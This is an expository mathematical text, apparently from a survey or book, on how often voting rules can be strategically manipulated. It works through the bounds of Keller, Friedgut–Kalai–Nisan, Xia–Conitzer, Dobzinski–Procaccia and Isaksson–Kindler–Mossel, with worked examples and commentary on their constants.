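The exponent 3 is the best possible, as shown by a rule that always ranks b above a. The rule also ranks b above c unless an unusually large majority prefers c, and c above a unless an equally large majority prefers a. We set the required majorities so that each exception occurs on a share ε of profiles. The rule's distance from the nearest rule without cycles is ε, because removing either exception leaves one candidate always first or always last. A cycle occurs exactly when both exceptions occur.

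Let N₁ and N₂ be the two margins, scaled to have variance 1, and let t be the level both must reach. Since their correlation is −1/3, the sum N₁ + N₂ has variance 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. If both margins reach t, the sum reaches 2t, which happens with probability roughly exp(−(2t)²/(2 · 4/3)) = exp(−3t²/2). A single margin reaches t with probability ε, roughly exp(−t²/2), so the cycle has probability about ε³. Keller's precise calculation adds only a logarithmic factor. When each exception occurs on 1 per cent of profiles, cycles occur on about 3.5 profiles in a million, whereas independent exceptions would coincide on 100 in a million.

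The exponent depends on how we measure distance. Keller also considered the smallest distance from any of f, g and h to a constant function or a dictatorship. With this measure, the exponent falls towards 9/8 for small ε, again with a matching example.

Keller's constant c is extremely small. The new argument gives a cycle probability of at least ε³/50,000, but only for distances below 2^(−500,003). For larger distances, Keller applied Mossel's theorem with ε = 2^(−500,003), which gives exp(−C/ε²¹) = exp(−C · 2^10,500,063). At ordinary distances, applying Mossel's bound directly gives a better result. For ε = 0.1, it gives exp(−C · 10²¹), which is tiny but vastly larger than Keller's bound.

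### The 2011 manipulation theorem

With Keller's theorem in place of Kalai's, Friedgut and colleagues could drop neutrality.

> Suppose a voting rule on three candidates is ε-far from every dictatorship and from every rule with at most two possible winners, where ε > 0. Then M₁ + M₂ + … + M_n ≥ Cε⁶, where C > 0 is a constant that does not depend on ε, the number of voters or the rule.

With three candidates, being ε-far from every rule with at most two possible winners means that each candidate wins in at least a fraction ε of profiles. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking meets both conditions with ε of about 1/3. For neutral rules, the bound of order ε² from 2008 still holds.

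As before, T is the sum of the M_i, and q is the share of profiles with a minority preference, where the elected candidate loses some pairwise comparison. We know that cycles occur only at such profiles and that q ≤ 3√(6T). Let d be the distance of the pairwise rule from the nearest one without cycles. If that nearest rule always puts a first, the voting rule elects a on all but a share d + q of profiles, so b wins on at most that share. If it always puts a last, a wins on at most a share d + q. If it copies one voter's ranking, the voting rule is within d + q of that voter's dictatorship. In all three cases, ε ≤ d + q. In the only remaining case, the nearest rule is a reversed dictatorship, and the voter whose ranking it reverses can manipulate most of the time.

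So at least one of q and d is ε/2 or more. If q is, then T ≥ ε²/216, which is more than we need. If d is, Keller's theorem gives a cycle probability of at least c(ε/2)³, and therefore

3√(6T) ≥ cε³/8, or T ≥ c²ε⁶/3,456.

The cube comes from Keller's theorem, and squaring to remove the root turns it into a sixth power.

Nobody has shown that the sixth power is necessary. Suppose a wins unless k fixed voters all have b, or all have c, as their first choice, in which case that candidate wins. Then b and c each win on a share ε = 1/3ᵏ of profiles. One of the k voters can manipulate if the other k − 1 agree on b and this voter ranks c, b, a, or the same with b and c exchanged. A random ballot puts the right candidate first with probability 1/3, so

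M_i = 2 · 1/3ᵏ⁻¹ · 1/6 · 1/3 = 1/3ᵏ⁺¹,

and T = kε/3. With six such voters, ε is about 0.0014 and T about 0.0027, while ε⁶ is about 7 · 10⁻¹⁸.

### How small the constants are

The 2011 article gives the order of Keller's constant as exp(2^(−10,000,000)), which is almost exactly 1. This must be a misprint, because Keller's own formula, exp(−C · 2^10,500,063), has the minus sign in front of the power of two. The intended order is therefore roughly exp(−2^10,000,000). Unless Mossel's constant C is extraordinarily small, Keller's constant is so close to zero that the number of zeros after its decimal point has about three million digits.

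Friedgut and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that uses Mossel's bound with n in the denominator. It gives

T ≥ C′ε⁶/n⁶, with C′ of about 10⁻⁸ according to the article.

This bound falls as n grows, but it is stronger than the other one for any realistic electorate, because even a million voters reduce it by a factor of only 10³⁶. The value of C′ appears too large. Inserting c = 1/(36,000n³) into c²ε⁶/3,456 gives a constant of about 2 · 10⁻¹³, and we get 10⁻⁸ only if we don't square the 1/36,000.

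For plurality with a million voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, T is about 81. Mossel's bound covers distances up to about 0.03, so the largest ε we can use is about 0.06, and the corrected bound gives T ≥ 10⁻⁵⁶. With fewer than about 37 voters, the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives a better bound, since it guarantees one manipulation pair and so T ≥ 1/6ⁿ⁺¹. The 2011 theorem shows that T cannot tend to 0 as the electorate grows while ε stays fixed, but its constants give almost no information about any particular election.

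### Relaxing independence

Mossel and Keller kept independence of irrelevant alternatives and allowed occasional cycles. Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, required a consistent outcome every time and allowed occasional violations of a similar condition, *independence of rankings*. This condition requires that a candidate's position in the outcome depend only on the positions voters give that candidate. When the outcome is a single winner, whether candidate a wins may depend only on where each voter ranks a. Plurality violates this in the nine-voter election, where a loses after the last voter moves b to the top but keeps a in third place.

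Falik and Friedgut redraw one voter's ballot at random, keeping one candidate's position fixed, and take the probability that this candidate's result changes. They measure violations by the sum of these probabilities over all voters and candidates. If the sum is at most ε, the rule is within a distance of order ε times a power of m from either a constant rule or one that depends on a single voter in a fixed way. The theorem covers rules that return a full ranking, a single winner, or something in between, such as a president and two vice-presidents. The proof uses *representation theory*, which extends Fourier analysis from lists of signs to lists of permutations by replacing the characters with matrices.

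The theorem also gives a lower bound on manipulation, but in a broader sense than ours. Falik and Friedgut consider each candidate separately and assume that whether a voter wants that candidate to win depends only on where the voter ranks the candidate. Under the preferences they call natural, a voter with the ranking a, b, c wants b not to win, since b is not the voter's favourite. A false ballot that changes the winner from b to c then counts as a manipulation, even though the voter likes c less. Frequent manipulations of this kind do not imply frequent manipulations in the ordinary sense. For the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem itself, Falik and Friedgut report only partial success, because the matrix that counts violations loses the symmetry and positivity their method needs.

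### Approximate polymorphisms

More recent work treats Arrow's theorem as one case of a general problem. The voters' answers form a table with one row per voter and one column per question, as in the table for Condorcet's cycle. Let P be the set of permitted rows. A *polymorphism* of P is a choice of one function for each column such that, whenever all the voters' rows are in P, the row of results is in P too. (Some authors use the word only when all columns have the same function.) For three candidates, P consists of the six triples of signs in which the signs are not all equal, and its polymorphisms are exactly the pairwise rules that never produce a cycle. Majority voting is not one of them, because Condorcet's three permitted rows give (+, +, +), which is not in P.

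Other sets P describe other collective decisions. For example, a panel might vote on whether A is true, whether B is true, and whether both are true. The majority answers can contradict one another, as they can in an election.

An *approximate* polymorphism gives a permitted result with high probability when the rows are random. Alekseev and Filmus proved in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (2025) that for yes/no questions, every approximate polymorphism is close to an exact one, whatever the set P. The required accuracy does not depend on the number of voters. The theorem holds whenever voters are independent and every permitted row has positive probability. For rankings, the corresponding extension of Mossel's theorem was already possible, because *On reverse hypercontractivity* (2011) had generalised the lemma on correlated lists.

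Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, points out that Mossel's theorem is the special case in which P contains the rows that come from rankings. The general theorem has a much weaker bound. To guarantee a distance of at most ε, the probability of a forbidden result may have to be below 1 divided by a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows as ε shrinks. Mossel's published bound is exponential. Filmus describes the dependence in Mossel's theorem as linear, but Keller's example rules out a linear bound.

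These theorems are not directly about manipulation. A polymorphism combines the answers to each question separately, whereas a voting rule may use every ballot in full. The theorems are also about whether a result is permitted, not whether a voter gains by changing it. For three candidates, we could replace Keller's theorem in the 2011 proof with that of Alekseev and Filmus, but the bound on T would only get worse. Their theorem allows a choice of distribution, but we could not use that freedom here because the step from single voters to fibres counts all profiles as equally likely.

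## Why the proof stops at three candidates, and the partial results of 2008

Friedgut and colleagues could carry out most of the 2008 proof for any number of candidates, except for the inequality M^{a,b} ≤ 6T, which bounds the dependence on other candidates by the total manipulation power. "We do not know how to generalize this lemma to m > 3", they wrote. The gap remained in 2011, when Friedgut and colleagues published the parts that do generalise, hoping that somebody could build on them and avoid assuming neutrality.

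### From the whole electorate to a single voter

M^{a,b} can be defined for any number of candidates. We fix every voter's ranking of a and b, redraw everything else, and measure how often the winner changes from a to b. With four candidates, each voter has 12 possible rankings within a fibre, compared with three when c is the only other candidate. Neither paper explains where the proof of the inequality breaks down, but we can find out by working through the four-candidate case.

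Suppose one voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from a to t. If t has not overtaken a on the ballot, a voter whose true ranking is one of the two ballots can gain by casting the other, for the same reason as with three candidates. If t has overtaken a, there may be no manipulation. For example, if changing the ballot from a, d, b, c to d, a, b, c changes the winner from a to d, an honest vote elects the voter's first choice both times. The proof can therefore use only changes in which no candidate overtakes a or b.

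With three candidates, these are the changes that move c down. With four, c and d must each move down or stay in place relative to a and b. The table gives the number of rankings for each combination of positions when the voter's order of a and b is fixed.

| | d above both | d between them | d below both |
|---|---|---|---|
| c above both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c between them | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c below both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

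Each cell on the diagonal contains two rankings, because c and d are in the same position relative to a and b and either can be ahead of the other. A usable change stays in the same cell or moves down in the table, to the right, or both. Many pairs of rankings can't be compared in this way, because c would have to fall while d rises. So the rankings form only a partial order, whereas the three places for c formed a line.

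The three-candidate proof makes a set increasing by shifting it upwards in one voter's direction after another. This works because a shift in one direction never adds boundary edges in another. With four candidates, each voter has two directions. We can fix the order of a, b and d and move c down through four places, or fix the order of a, b and c and move d. A shift in one of these directions can add boundary edges in the other.

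A single voter is enough to show this. Suppose the voter ranks a above b, and the set A consists of the ballots (a, d, c, b), (a, c, d, b) and (a, c, b, d). Lowering d on these ballots never leads out of A, so A has no boundary edges in d's direction. We now shift A in c's direction.

| Order of the other three | Ballots before the shift | Ballots after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, b | a, c, d, b and a, d, c, b | a, d, c, b and a, d, b, c |
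| a, b, d | a, c, b, d | a, b, d, c |

The new set contains the ranking a, d, c, b but not a, c, b, d, so moving d from second place to last now leads out of the set. The shift removed four boundary edges in c's direction and created four in d's direction. Repeating the procedure for each direction in turn therefore need not produce an increasing set, and we can no longer bound the number of new points by the original number of boundary edges. Another procedure might work better, but none is obvious.

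After shifting, the three-candidate proof uses Harris's inequality, by which increasing sets are positively correlated. Its best-known generalisation, the FKG inequality of Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre (1971), also covers points with unequal weights, such as the cells in the first table. It requires that, for every pair of cells, the product of the weights of their *meet* and *join* be at least the product of the pair's own weights. The meet takes the higher of the two positions for c and the higher of the two for d, and the join takes the lower ones.

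The table violates this condition. The cell with c above and d below has weight 1, and the cell with both between has weight 2. Their meet has c above and d between, and their join has c between and d below. Both have weight 1. The product of the weights is therefore 1 for the meet and join but 2 for the original cells, so we cannot apply the standard FKG inequality.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the conclusion still holds here. We get the weights in the table by choosing one of the three positions for c at random, then giving d the same position with probability 1/4 and an independent random position otherwise. Moving c down can therefore only make low positions for d more likely. Take two increasing sets and let α and β be their shares among the rankings with a given position of c. When c is fixed, only d varies, so the argument for a line shows that the intersection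 has share at least αβ. Both α and β can only grow as c moves down, so the average of αβ is at least the product of the averages. Applying this argument to one voter after another extends the result to any number of voters.

So Harris's inequality still holds with four candidates, even though the usual condition for it fails. The serious difficulty is turning two arbitrary disjoint sets into increasing ones without creating more new points than the number of manipulations can account for.

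### Pairwise winners and cycles

Constructing the pairwise rule causes no such difficulty. As before, the elected candidate is the pairwise winner unless the profile is a minority preference. If no M^{a,b} exceeds η, the probability that there is no pairwise winner is at most m(m − 1)/2 · √η, or √η for each pair of candidates.

With more than three candidates, however, a profile can have both a pairwise winner and a cycle. The theorems of Mossel and Keller still hold, but they give a lower bound on the probability of a cycle, and we need a lower bound on the probability that there is no pairwise winner. For example, suppose a rule always puts d first and compares a, b and c by majority. In a large electorate, this rule cycles on about 8.8 per cent of profiles and is far from every rule without cycles, but d is the pairwise winner on every profile.

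This rule is not neutral, but for neutral rules, Friedgut and colleagues found a way to use cycles among three candidates to show that a pairwise winner can be missing among more. Let w(m) be the probability that a neutral pairwise rule has a pairwise winner among m candidates when it uses the same odd function f to compare each pair. If we drop a candidate, f stays the same and the rankings of the remaining candidates are still uniformly distributed, so we can compare w(m) for different m.

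Number the candidates from 1 to m, and let Xⱼ be 1 if candidate j beats candidate 1 and 0 otherwise. Candidate 1 is the pairwise winner exactly when every Xⱼ is 0. Since all candidates are equally likely to be the pairwise winner,

w(m)/m = E[(1 − X₂)(1 − X₃) … (1 − X_m)].

When we multiply out the brackets, we get averages of products such as X₂X₃. This product is 1 if candidate 1 loses to both 2 and 3. Reversing all ballots turns losses into victories, so candidate 1 loses to both as often as it beats both, and the average is w(3)/3. In the same way, a product of k − 1 of the Xⱼ has average w(k)/k, and a single Xⱼ has average 1/2. For four candidates this gives

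w(4)/4 = 1 − 3 · 1/2 + 3 · w(3)/3 − w(4)/4,

and therefore

**w(4) = 2w(3) − 1.**

The probability of having no pairwise winner is exactly twice as high with four candidates as with three. For majority voting in a large electorate, the probability that there is a pairwise winner is about 0.912 with three candidates, w(3), and about 0.825 with four, w(4). With only three voters, these probabilities are 17/18 and 8/9.

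The same expansion fails for five candidates. The product of all four Xⱼ now has a plus sign, so w(5)/5 appears on both sides and cancels, and what remains is the identity for four candidates again. Friedgut and colleagues get round this by adding a sixth candidate. The expansion for six is

w(6)/6 = 1 − 5/2 + 10 · w(3)/3 − 10 · w(4)/4 + 5 · w(5)/5 − w(6)/6,

and after we replace w(4) by 2w(3) − 1, it becomes

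w(5) = w(6)/3 + 5w(3)/3 − 1.

Since w(6) is at most 1, the probability that a rule produces no pairwise winner is at least 5/3 times as high with five candidates as with three. The table gives w(m) for two functions in a large electorate. The first row comes from the normal approximation. In the second row, the comparisons are practically independent coin tosses, so w(m) is m/2^(m−1).

| Function | Three candidates | Four | Five | Six |
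|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.749 | 0.685 |
| Product of all signs (odd number of voters) | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.188 |

In their 2008 appendix, Friedgut and colleagues report that they were unable to extend the method further. We can see the problem in the six-candidate identity, which becomes v(6) = 3v(5) − 5v(3) if we write v(m) for the probability 1 − w(m) of having no pairwise winner. Our only lower bound on v(5) is 5v(3)/3, which gives only v(6) ≥ 0.

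For six or more candidates, the authors therefore use induction. They divide the candidates into groups of three, four or five. If no group has a pairwise winner within it, there is none overall, because an overall winner would also win its own group. The voters' rankings within separate groups are independent under impartial culture, so the probability of having no winner is at least the product of the probabilities for the groups. Let ε be the distance of f from the nearest function that copies or reverses one voter's sign. By Kalai's theorem and the two identities, each group contributes a factor of at least Cε, and we can always manage with ⌊m/3⌋ groups, that is, m/3 rounded down. The bound is

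v(m) ≥ (Cε)^⌊m/3⌋.

This bound falls exponentially as candidates are added, although the real probability probably rises. For majority voting with six candidates, two groups of three give a bound of 0.088², or about 0.8 per cent, but the true figure is 31.5 per cent. With 30 candidates, the bound is about 3 in 100 billion. Friedgut and colleagues conjecture that for any fixed ε, v(m) tends to 1 as m grows. In support, they cite Mossel's calculation that for majority voting and similar functions in large electorates, the probability of a pairwise winner falls roughly like 1/m.

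For four candidates, however, the identity is good enough to bring the rest of the proof to an explicit end. Let d be the distance of f from the nearest function that copies one voter's sign, and assume that no reversed sign is closer. With the constant 1/14 for three candidates, the pairwise rule lacks a winner with probability at least d/7. It lacks one only at minority preferences, so their probability q is at least d/7. The rule agrees with the voter on all six pairs on all but a share 6d of profiles, so the voting rule is within 6d + q ≤ 43q of a dictatorship. Since q ≤ 6√M^{a,b}, a neutral voting rule that is ε-far from every dictatorship satisfies

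M^{a,b} ≥ ε²/66,564.

Redrawing the positions of c and d on all ballots at once changes the winner from a to b reasonably often. The proof lacks only an inequality that converts these collective changes into manipulations by single voters.

### The number of possible ballots

Even a complete extension of the three-candidate proof to m candidates might not have given the bound that Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan conjectured, which falls only polynomially in m. When a voter can manipulate the election, a random ballot from that voter is only guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 1/m!, which is 1/6 with three candidates and 1/3,628,800 with ten.

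Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, note that converting a bound on manipulable profiles directly into one for random ballots loses a factor of m!. For familiar rules this factor is far too pessimistic. Under plurality, a random ballot puts the right candidate first with probability 1/m, and the order of the others doesn't matter. But a voting rule may respond to one exact ranking, and a proof for all rules has to allow for that.

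To avoid this loss, a random manipulation has to make a smaller change to the honest ballot. Isaksson and his co-authors reorder four adjacent candidates and leave the rest in place. A voter then has at most 24(m − 3) reorderings to try, or 168 with ten candidates. A bound for such small changes is also more useful for the computational question, because a voter could check all of them by computer.

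### Xia and Conitzer: a fixed number of candidates

Two papers from 2008 extended the theorem in part by assuming more about the voting rule. In *A sufficient condition for voting rules to be frequently manipulable*, Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer kept the number of candidates fixed but allowed any number of voters. They showed that a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least a constant times 1/n if the rule is anonymous and meets four further conditions, which Friedgut and colleagues list as follows:

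- **Homogeneity:** replacing every ballot by the same number of copies doesn't change the winner.
- **Non-imposition:** every candidate can win.
- **Cancelling out:** adding one ballot for each of the m! rankings doesn't change the winner.
- **Stability:** certain outcomes are robust, in the sense that they survive if a small fixed share of the voters switch to a particular ranking. The exact condition is complicated.

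Neutrality is not one of the theorem's conditions, although Isaksson and colleagues regard the cancelling-out condition as related to it. The theorem can therefore apply to anonymous rules that the 2008 theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan excludes.

Xia and Conitzer verified the conditions for several well-known rules, including the single transferable vote and all rules that give points for positions on the ballot, such as plurality and the Borda count. They also verified them for three rules based on majority votes between pairs of candidates. *Copeland's rule* elects the candidate who wins the most of these votes. *Maximin* elects the candidate whose worst result against any rival is the least bad. *Ranked pairs* goes through the majority results from the largest margin to the smallest, skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted, and elects the candidate at the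 top of the resulting ranking.

The proof follows the strategy of Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, and extends their step from many voters to one under these conditions. The case where only one candidate moves shows how extra assumptions can help. If every voter's ranking of the candidates other than c is fixed, each voter has m places for c, and these form a line. When a voter moves c down and a stops winning, the other candidates keep their order, so one of the two ballots is a manipulation of the other. Shifting and Harris's inequality work on these smaller fibres as they did with three candidates. If μ is the probability that a wins at one random profile of such a fibre and b wins at another random profile of the same fibre, the total manipulation power T is at least μ/m!.

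This is weaker than the missing inequality, because M^{a,b} allows all candidates other than a and b to move at once, and a large M^{a,b} does not immediately give a large μ. But we may be able to estimate μ directly for particular rules.

Under the Borda count and impartial culture, the difference between the totals of a and b is typically of order √n. Placing c between a and b changes the difference between their scores on that ballot by one point, so redrawing the position of c on every ballot typically changes the difference between their totals by order √n too. The same is true of the other pairs of candidates. In a large electorate, the probability that a wins before c is redrawn and b wins afterwards therefore stays above a positive constant. T then does too, and a random ballot by a random voter succeeds as a manipulation with probability at least a constant times 1/n.

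Xia and Conitzer's conditions make similar reasoning possible for rules that don't use points. An anonymous rule depends only on the number of ballots with each ranking. If the rule is also homogeneous and satisfies cancelling out, we can subtract equal numbers of all the rankings and rescale what remains. The winner then depends only on the proportions between the deviations from an even split. Under impartial culture, these deviations are approximately normal in a large electorate, so an outcome that holds over a range of proportions keeps a positive probability as n grows. Robustness matters because an outcome that required exact proportions might become increasingly rare.

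Isaksson and colleagues consider the need for robust outcomes the most important restriction. They also point out that the theorem does not show how the frequency of manipulation depends on the number of candidates, m, so it has no consequences for computational hardness.

### Dobzinski and Procaccia: two voters

In *Frequent manipulability of elections: The case of two voters*, Shahar Dobzinski and Ariel Procaccia instead fixed the number of voters at two and allowed any number of candidates. They assumed that the rule is *Pareto optimal*, meaning it never elects b if both voters rank some other candidate a above b. If such a rule is ε-far from every dictatorship, a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least ε/m⁸.

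This bound is polynomial in m, as Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan had conjectured for the general case. It is proportional to ε rather than ε². Friedgut and colleagues describe the proof techniques as relatively simple.

We can test the theorem on the Borda count with two voters, three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking. The rule is Pareto optimal, because a candidate whom both voters rank above b has a lower total than b. Each voter's favourite wins at 23 of the 36 profiles, so the rule is at distance 13/36 from the nearest dictatorship. Each voter can manipulate at seven profiles, with no overlap, which accounts for Kelly's total of 14. Exactly one false ballot works at each of these profiles, so a random voter's random ballot succeeds with probability 7/216, or about 3.2 per cent. The theorem guarantees at least 13/36 divided by 3⁸, or about 0.0055 per cent.

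Mossel and Rácz argue that Pareto optimality, though a natural requirement in classical social choice theory, is a very strong assumption here. A candidate whom both voters rank first must win, so every candidate wins with probability at least 1/m². This excludes all rules under which some candidate is very unlikely to win.

The single-voter case shows even more clearly how much the assumption rules out. The only Pareto-optimal rule for one voter elects that voter's first choice. But for any non-empty set of candidates, the rule that elects the voter's favourite within that set also cannot be manipulated. With m candidates there are 2ᵐ − 1 such rules, or 1,023 for ten candidates, and a general theorem has to be stated in terms of a rule's distance from all of them.

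Dobzinski and Procaccia suggested that their two-voter result might extend to any number of voters. They hoped to modify Lars-Gunnar Svensson's inductive argument, which extends the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from two voters to n. An obvious way to get a two-voter rule from a larger election is to fix all the other ballots. But Mossel and Rácz observe that the resulting rule need not be Pareto optimal even if the original rule is, so the two-voter theorem may not apply. For example, under plurality with nine voters, if seven rank a first, a wins even when the other two both rank b above a.

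We could instead divide the voters into two groups and have everyone in a group submit the same ballot. This preserves Pareto optimality, because any preference the two groups share is unanimous. But each division covers very few of the possible profiles, only 36 of 10,077,696 with nine voters and three candidates.

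## Four or more candidates treated equally: the geometric proof of 2009

In 2009 Isaksson and colleagues proved that manipulable profiles are common for neutral rules with four or more candidates and any number of voters. They treat the profiles as points in a space, divide them into regions according to the winner, and show that three regions meet in many places. Their proof never converts the voting rule into a pairwise rule, which was the step that blocked the 2008 method at four candidates. It also uses no Fourier analysis and, as they point out, no version of Arrow's theorem.

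> Suppose a neutral voting rule on m ≥ 4 candidates is ε-far from every rule that depends on only one voter's ballot. Then the share of profiles that are manipulable is at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰).

The same bound holds if we count only profiles at which some voter can manipulate by reordering at most four adjacent candidates on the ballot. If we pick a random voter and a random block of four adjacent candidates on that voter's ballot, and shuffle the four at random, the published bound gives a probability of at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴) that the manipulation succeeds. The theorem implies a slightly stronger bound. Since there are n voters, m − 3 blocks of four and 24 orders for each block, the shuffle succeeds with probability at least ε²/(240,000n⁴m³¹).

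The theorem measures distance from all neutral rules that depend on one voter, a larger set than the 2008 theorem uses. Each of these rules always elects that voter's kth choice for some fixed k, and only k = 1 is a dictatorship. Rules close to those with k > 1 are not real exceptions, because the voter can nearly always manipulate them, as with reversed dictatorships, here by moving their favourite to kth place.

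### Canonical paths

The proof represents each profile as a point, coloured by its winner, and joins two points with an edge if their profiles differ in exactly one voter's ballot. Every manipulation follows an edge between two colours. But many such edges are not manipulations, for example if a voter moves b above a and the winner changes from a to b. A long border between two colours is therefore not enough to show that there are many manipulations.

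To estimate the size of borders, Isaksson and colleagues adapt the *canonical path method*, for which they cite a 1990 paper by Jerrum and Sinclair. For example, let A be any set of four of a cube's eight corners. The method gives a lower bound on the number of edges that lead out of A.

We label each corner with three signs so that moving along an edge changes one sign. For every corner x in A and every corner y outside A, we take the route from x to y that changes the first sign if it differs from y's, then does the same for the second and the third. There are 4 · 4 = 16 routes, and each has to leave A along some edge.

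When a route uses an edge to change the second sign, it has already corrected the first sign and not yet touched the third. The edge and its direction therefore determine x and y except for the first sign of x and the third sign of y, so at most four routes can use the edge in that direction. The same bound holds for edges that change the first or third sign. At least 16/4 = 4 edges therefore lead out of A, and if A is a face of the cube, there are exactly four.

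If at most r routes use any one edge, the number of edges leading out of a set is at least the number of routes divided by r. The proof for voting rules needs routes that each pass close to a manipulable profile, with few routes sharing the same profile.

### Two large boundaries

The *boundary* between a and b for voter i consists of all edges along which only voter i's ballot changes and the winner goes from a to b. The proof needs two large boundaries, one between a and b for some voter i and one between c and d for a different voter j.

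For any voter k, two random profiles that share k's ballot but are otherwise independent have different winners with probability at least ε. To prove this, we compare our voting rule with a second rule that depends only on k's ballot and elects the candidate who wins most often under our rule when k casts that ballot. Because the second rule depends on one voter, the two rules disagree on at least a share ε of profiles. For each ballot of k, no candidate wins more often under our rule than the one the second rule elects, so the two profiles have the same winner with probability at most 1 − ε.

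We can turn the first profile into the second by replacing the other n − 1 ballots one at a time. If the winners differ, the winner must change at some step, so for at least one voter i, a random new ballot changes the winner with probability at least ε/n. Repeating the argument with i in place of k gives a second voter j with the same property.

There are m(m − 1) possible combinations of old and new winner, and under a neutral rule they are all equally likely. A new ballot from voter i thus changes the winner from a to b with probability at least ε/(nm(m − 1)), and a new ballot from voter j changes it from c to d with at least the same probability. Isaksson and colleagues use a less direct estimate and get ε/(nm²(m − 1)), which we adopt here to arrive at their result. Since there are (m!)ⁿ⁺¹ ways to choose a profile and a new ballot for one voter, each boundary has at least

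ε(m!)ⁿ⁺¹/(nm²(m − 1))

edges.

### From one boundary to the other

For each edge of the first boundary and each edge of the second, we fix a path from one to the other. Every point on the path is a pair of profiles, and we track the winners in both profiles.

Apart from i and j, each voter changes ballots twice on the way. The halfway ballot is the final ballot, except that we exchange a and b if necessary to put them in the same order as on the starting ballot. For example:

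| Stage | Ballot | Order of a and b | Order of c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a, d, c, b | a above b | d above c |
| Halfway | a, c, b, d | a above b | c above d |
| End | b, c, a, d | b above a | c above d |

The first change keeps the order of a and b, and the second keeps the order of c and d. The voters other than i and j make their first change one after another. Voters i and j then switch to their final ballots together in one step, and the others make their second change in reverse order. The path has 2n − 3 steps.

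At the start, a wins at one profile of the pair and b at the other. Suppose this stops being true when some voter k makes the first change. If the winner at one of the profiles has changed from a to b or from b to a, voter k can manipulate, because both of k's ballots rank a and b in the same order. Otherwise a third candidate e wins somewhere, as in this example:

| | Voter k's starting ballot | Voter k's halfway ballot |
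|---|---|---|
| Voter i's first ballot | a | e |
| Voter i's second ballot | b | b |

Three winners meet here, so if we fix all the other ballots, we get a voting rule for voters i and k under which at least three candidates can win. The winner does not depend on voter k alone, because a and b can each win with k's starting ballot. Nor does it depend on voter i alone, because a and e can each win with i's first ballot. By the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the two-voter rule has a manipulable profile. Adding the fixed ballots back gives a manipulable profile of the full rule.

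We can treat the second half of the path the same way, following it backwards from c and d. If the winners stay a and b throughout the first half and c and d throughout the second, the middle step leads directly from a pair of profiles with winners a and b to a pair with winners c and d. These four profiles have four different winners and differ only in the ballots of i and j, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

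Every path therefore leads to a manipulable profile that differs from some profile on the path in at most two ballots. Isaksson and colleagues believe they proved the first lower bound on how often more than two regions meet.

### Counting the paths

Many paths can lead to the same manipulable profile. To bound their number, we start from the manipulable profile and count the ways to reconstruct the path:

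- The profile may belong to any of the 2n − 3 steps.
- Two of its ballots may differ from those on the path, which leaves (m!)² possibilities for the profile on the path.
- Each voter's ballot on the path is compatible with m! combinations of starting and final ballots. If it is the starting ballot, the final one can be anything, and vice versa. If it is the halfway ballot, there are two possible final ballots and m!/2 possible starting ballots. For n voters this gives (m!)ⁿ combinations.
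- The paths start and end at pairs of profiles, and the second profile of each pair involves one more unknown ballot. This contributes another factor of (m!)².

Fewer than 2n(m!)ⁿ⁺⁴ paths can therefore share one manipulable profile. The number of paths is the product of the sizes of the two boundaries. Dividing it by 2n(m!)ⁿ⁺⁴, we find that at least a share

ε²/(2n³m⁶(m!)²)

of all profiles is manipulable. Two of the three factors of n come from the boundaries and the third from the length of the paths.

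### Why three candidates are not enough

The proof uses neutrality only to find the two boundaries. Isaksson and colleagues note that it works for any rule with two large boundaries, as long as they belong to different voters and separate pairs of candidates that have no candidate in common. A non-neutral rule might have large boundaries only between a and b and between a and c, and the proof would not apply to it because both pairs include a. With three candidates, any two pairs overlap, so the proof does not cover the case that Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan had solved.

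If the pairs overlap, the halfway ballot no longer works. Exchanging a and b on the ballot b, c, a gives a, c, b, which also reverses the order of a and c. We could instead choose a halfway ballot with a and b in their starting order and a and c in their final order, but then too many paths would pass through the same profiles.

Suppose a voter starts with a above b and ends with c above a. With three candidates, the halfway ballot has to be c, a, b. Three starting ballots and three final ballots fit this description, so nine combinations lead through this ballot. That is 1.5 times the six it would get if the 36 combinations of starting and final ballots were spread evenly over the six rankings. When all n voters have the ballot c, a, b, the factor grows to about 1.5ⁿ, and the resulting bound would be exponentially small.

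This crowding happens because a voter's order of a and b is correlated with their order of a and c. If the pairs are disjoint, a voter's order of a and b is independent of their order of c and d, so the combinations spread evenly. In 2012 Mossel and Rácz dealt with overlapping pairs using the reverse hypercontractivity lemma from Mossel's quantitative Arrow theorem.

### Swapping adjacent candidates

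The factor (m!)² in the first bound comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees a manipulable profile somewhere among the (m!)² combinations of two ballots but does not identify which one. To remove this factor, Isaksson and colleagues use a graph with fewer edges, where an edge joins two profiles only if they differ by a swap of two adjacent candidates on one ballot.

Such a swap changes the order of only two candidates. If it changes the winner from a to b but the swapped candidates are not a and b, the voter ranks a and b the same way on both ballots. The voter would then gain by casting one of these ballots when the other is their true ranking, which is a manipulation. So unless there is a manipulation, the winner can change from a to b only when a voter swaps a and b while they are adjacent on the ballot.

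The new paths use this. Before the middle step, they move c and d next to a and b on voter i's ballot, and a and b next to c and d on voter j's. The four profiles at the middle step then differ only in the order of these four candidates on two ballots. We can reorder the two blocks by adjacent swaps. If a fifth candidate wins, the swap that caused it did not involve that candidate, so it gives a manipulation. Otherwise we have a small election with two voters and four candidates. It has only 24² = 576 profiles, whatever m is, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem at least one of them is manipulable. The manipulating voter only needs to reorder the block of four. If a path leaves its boundary before the middle step, a block of three is enough.

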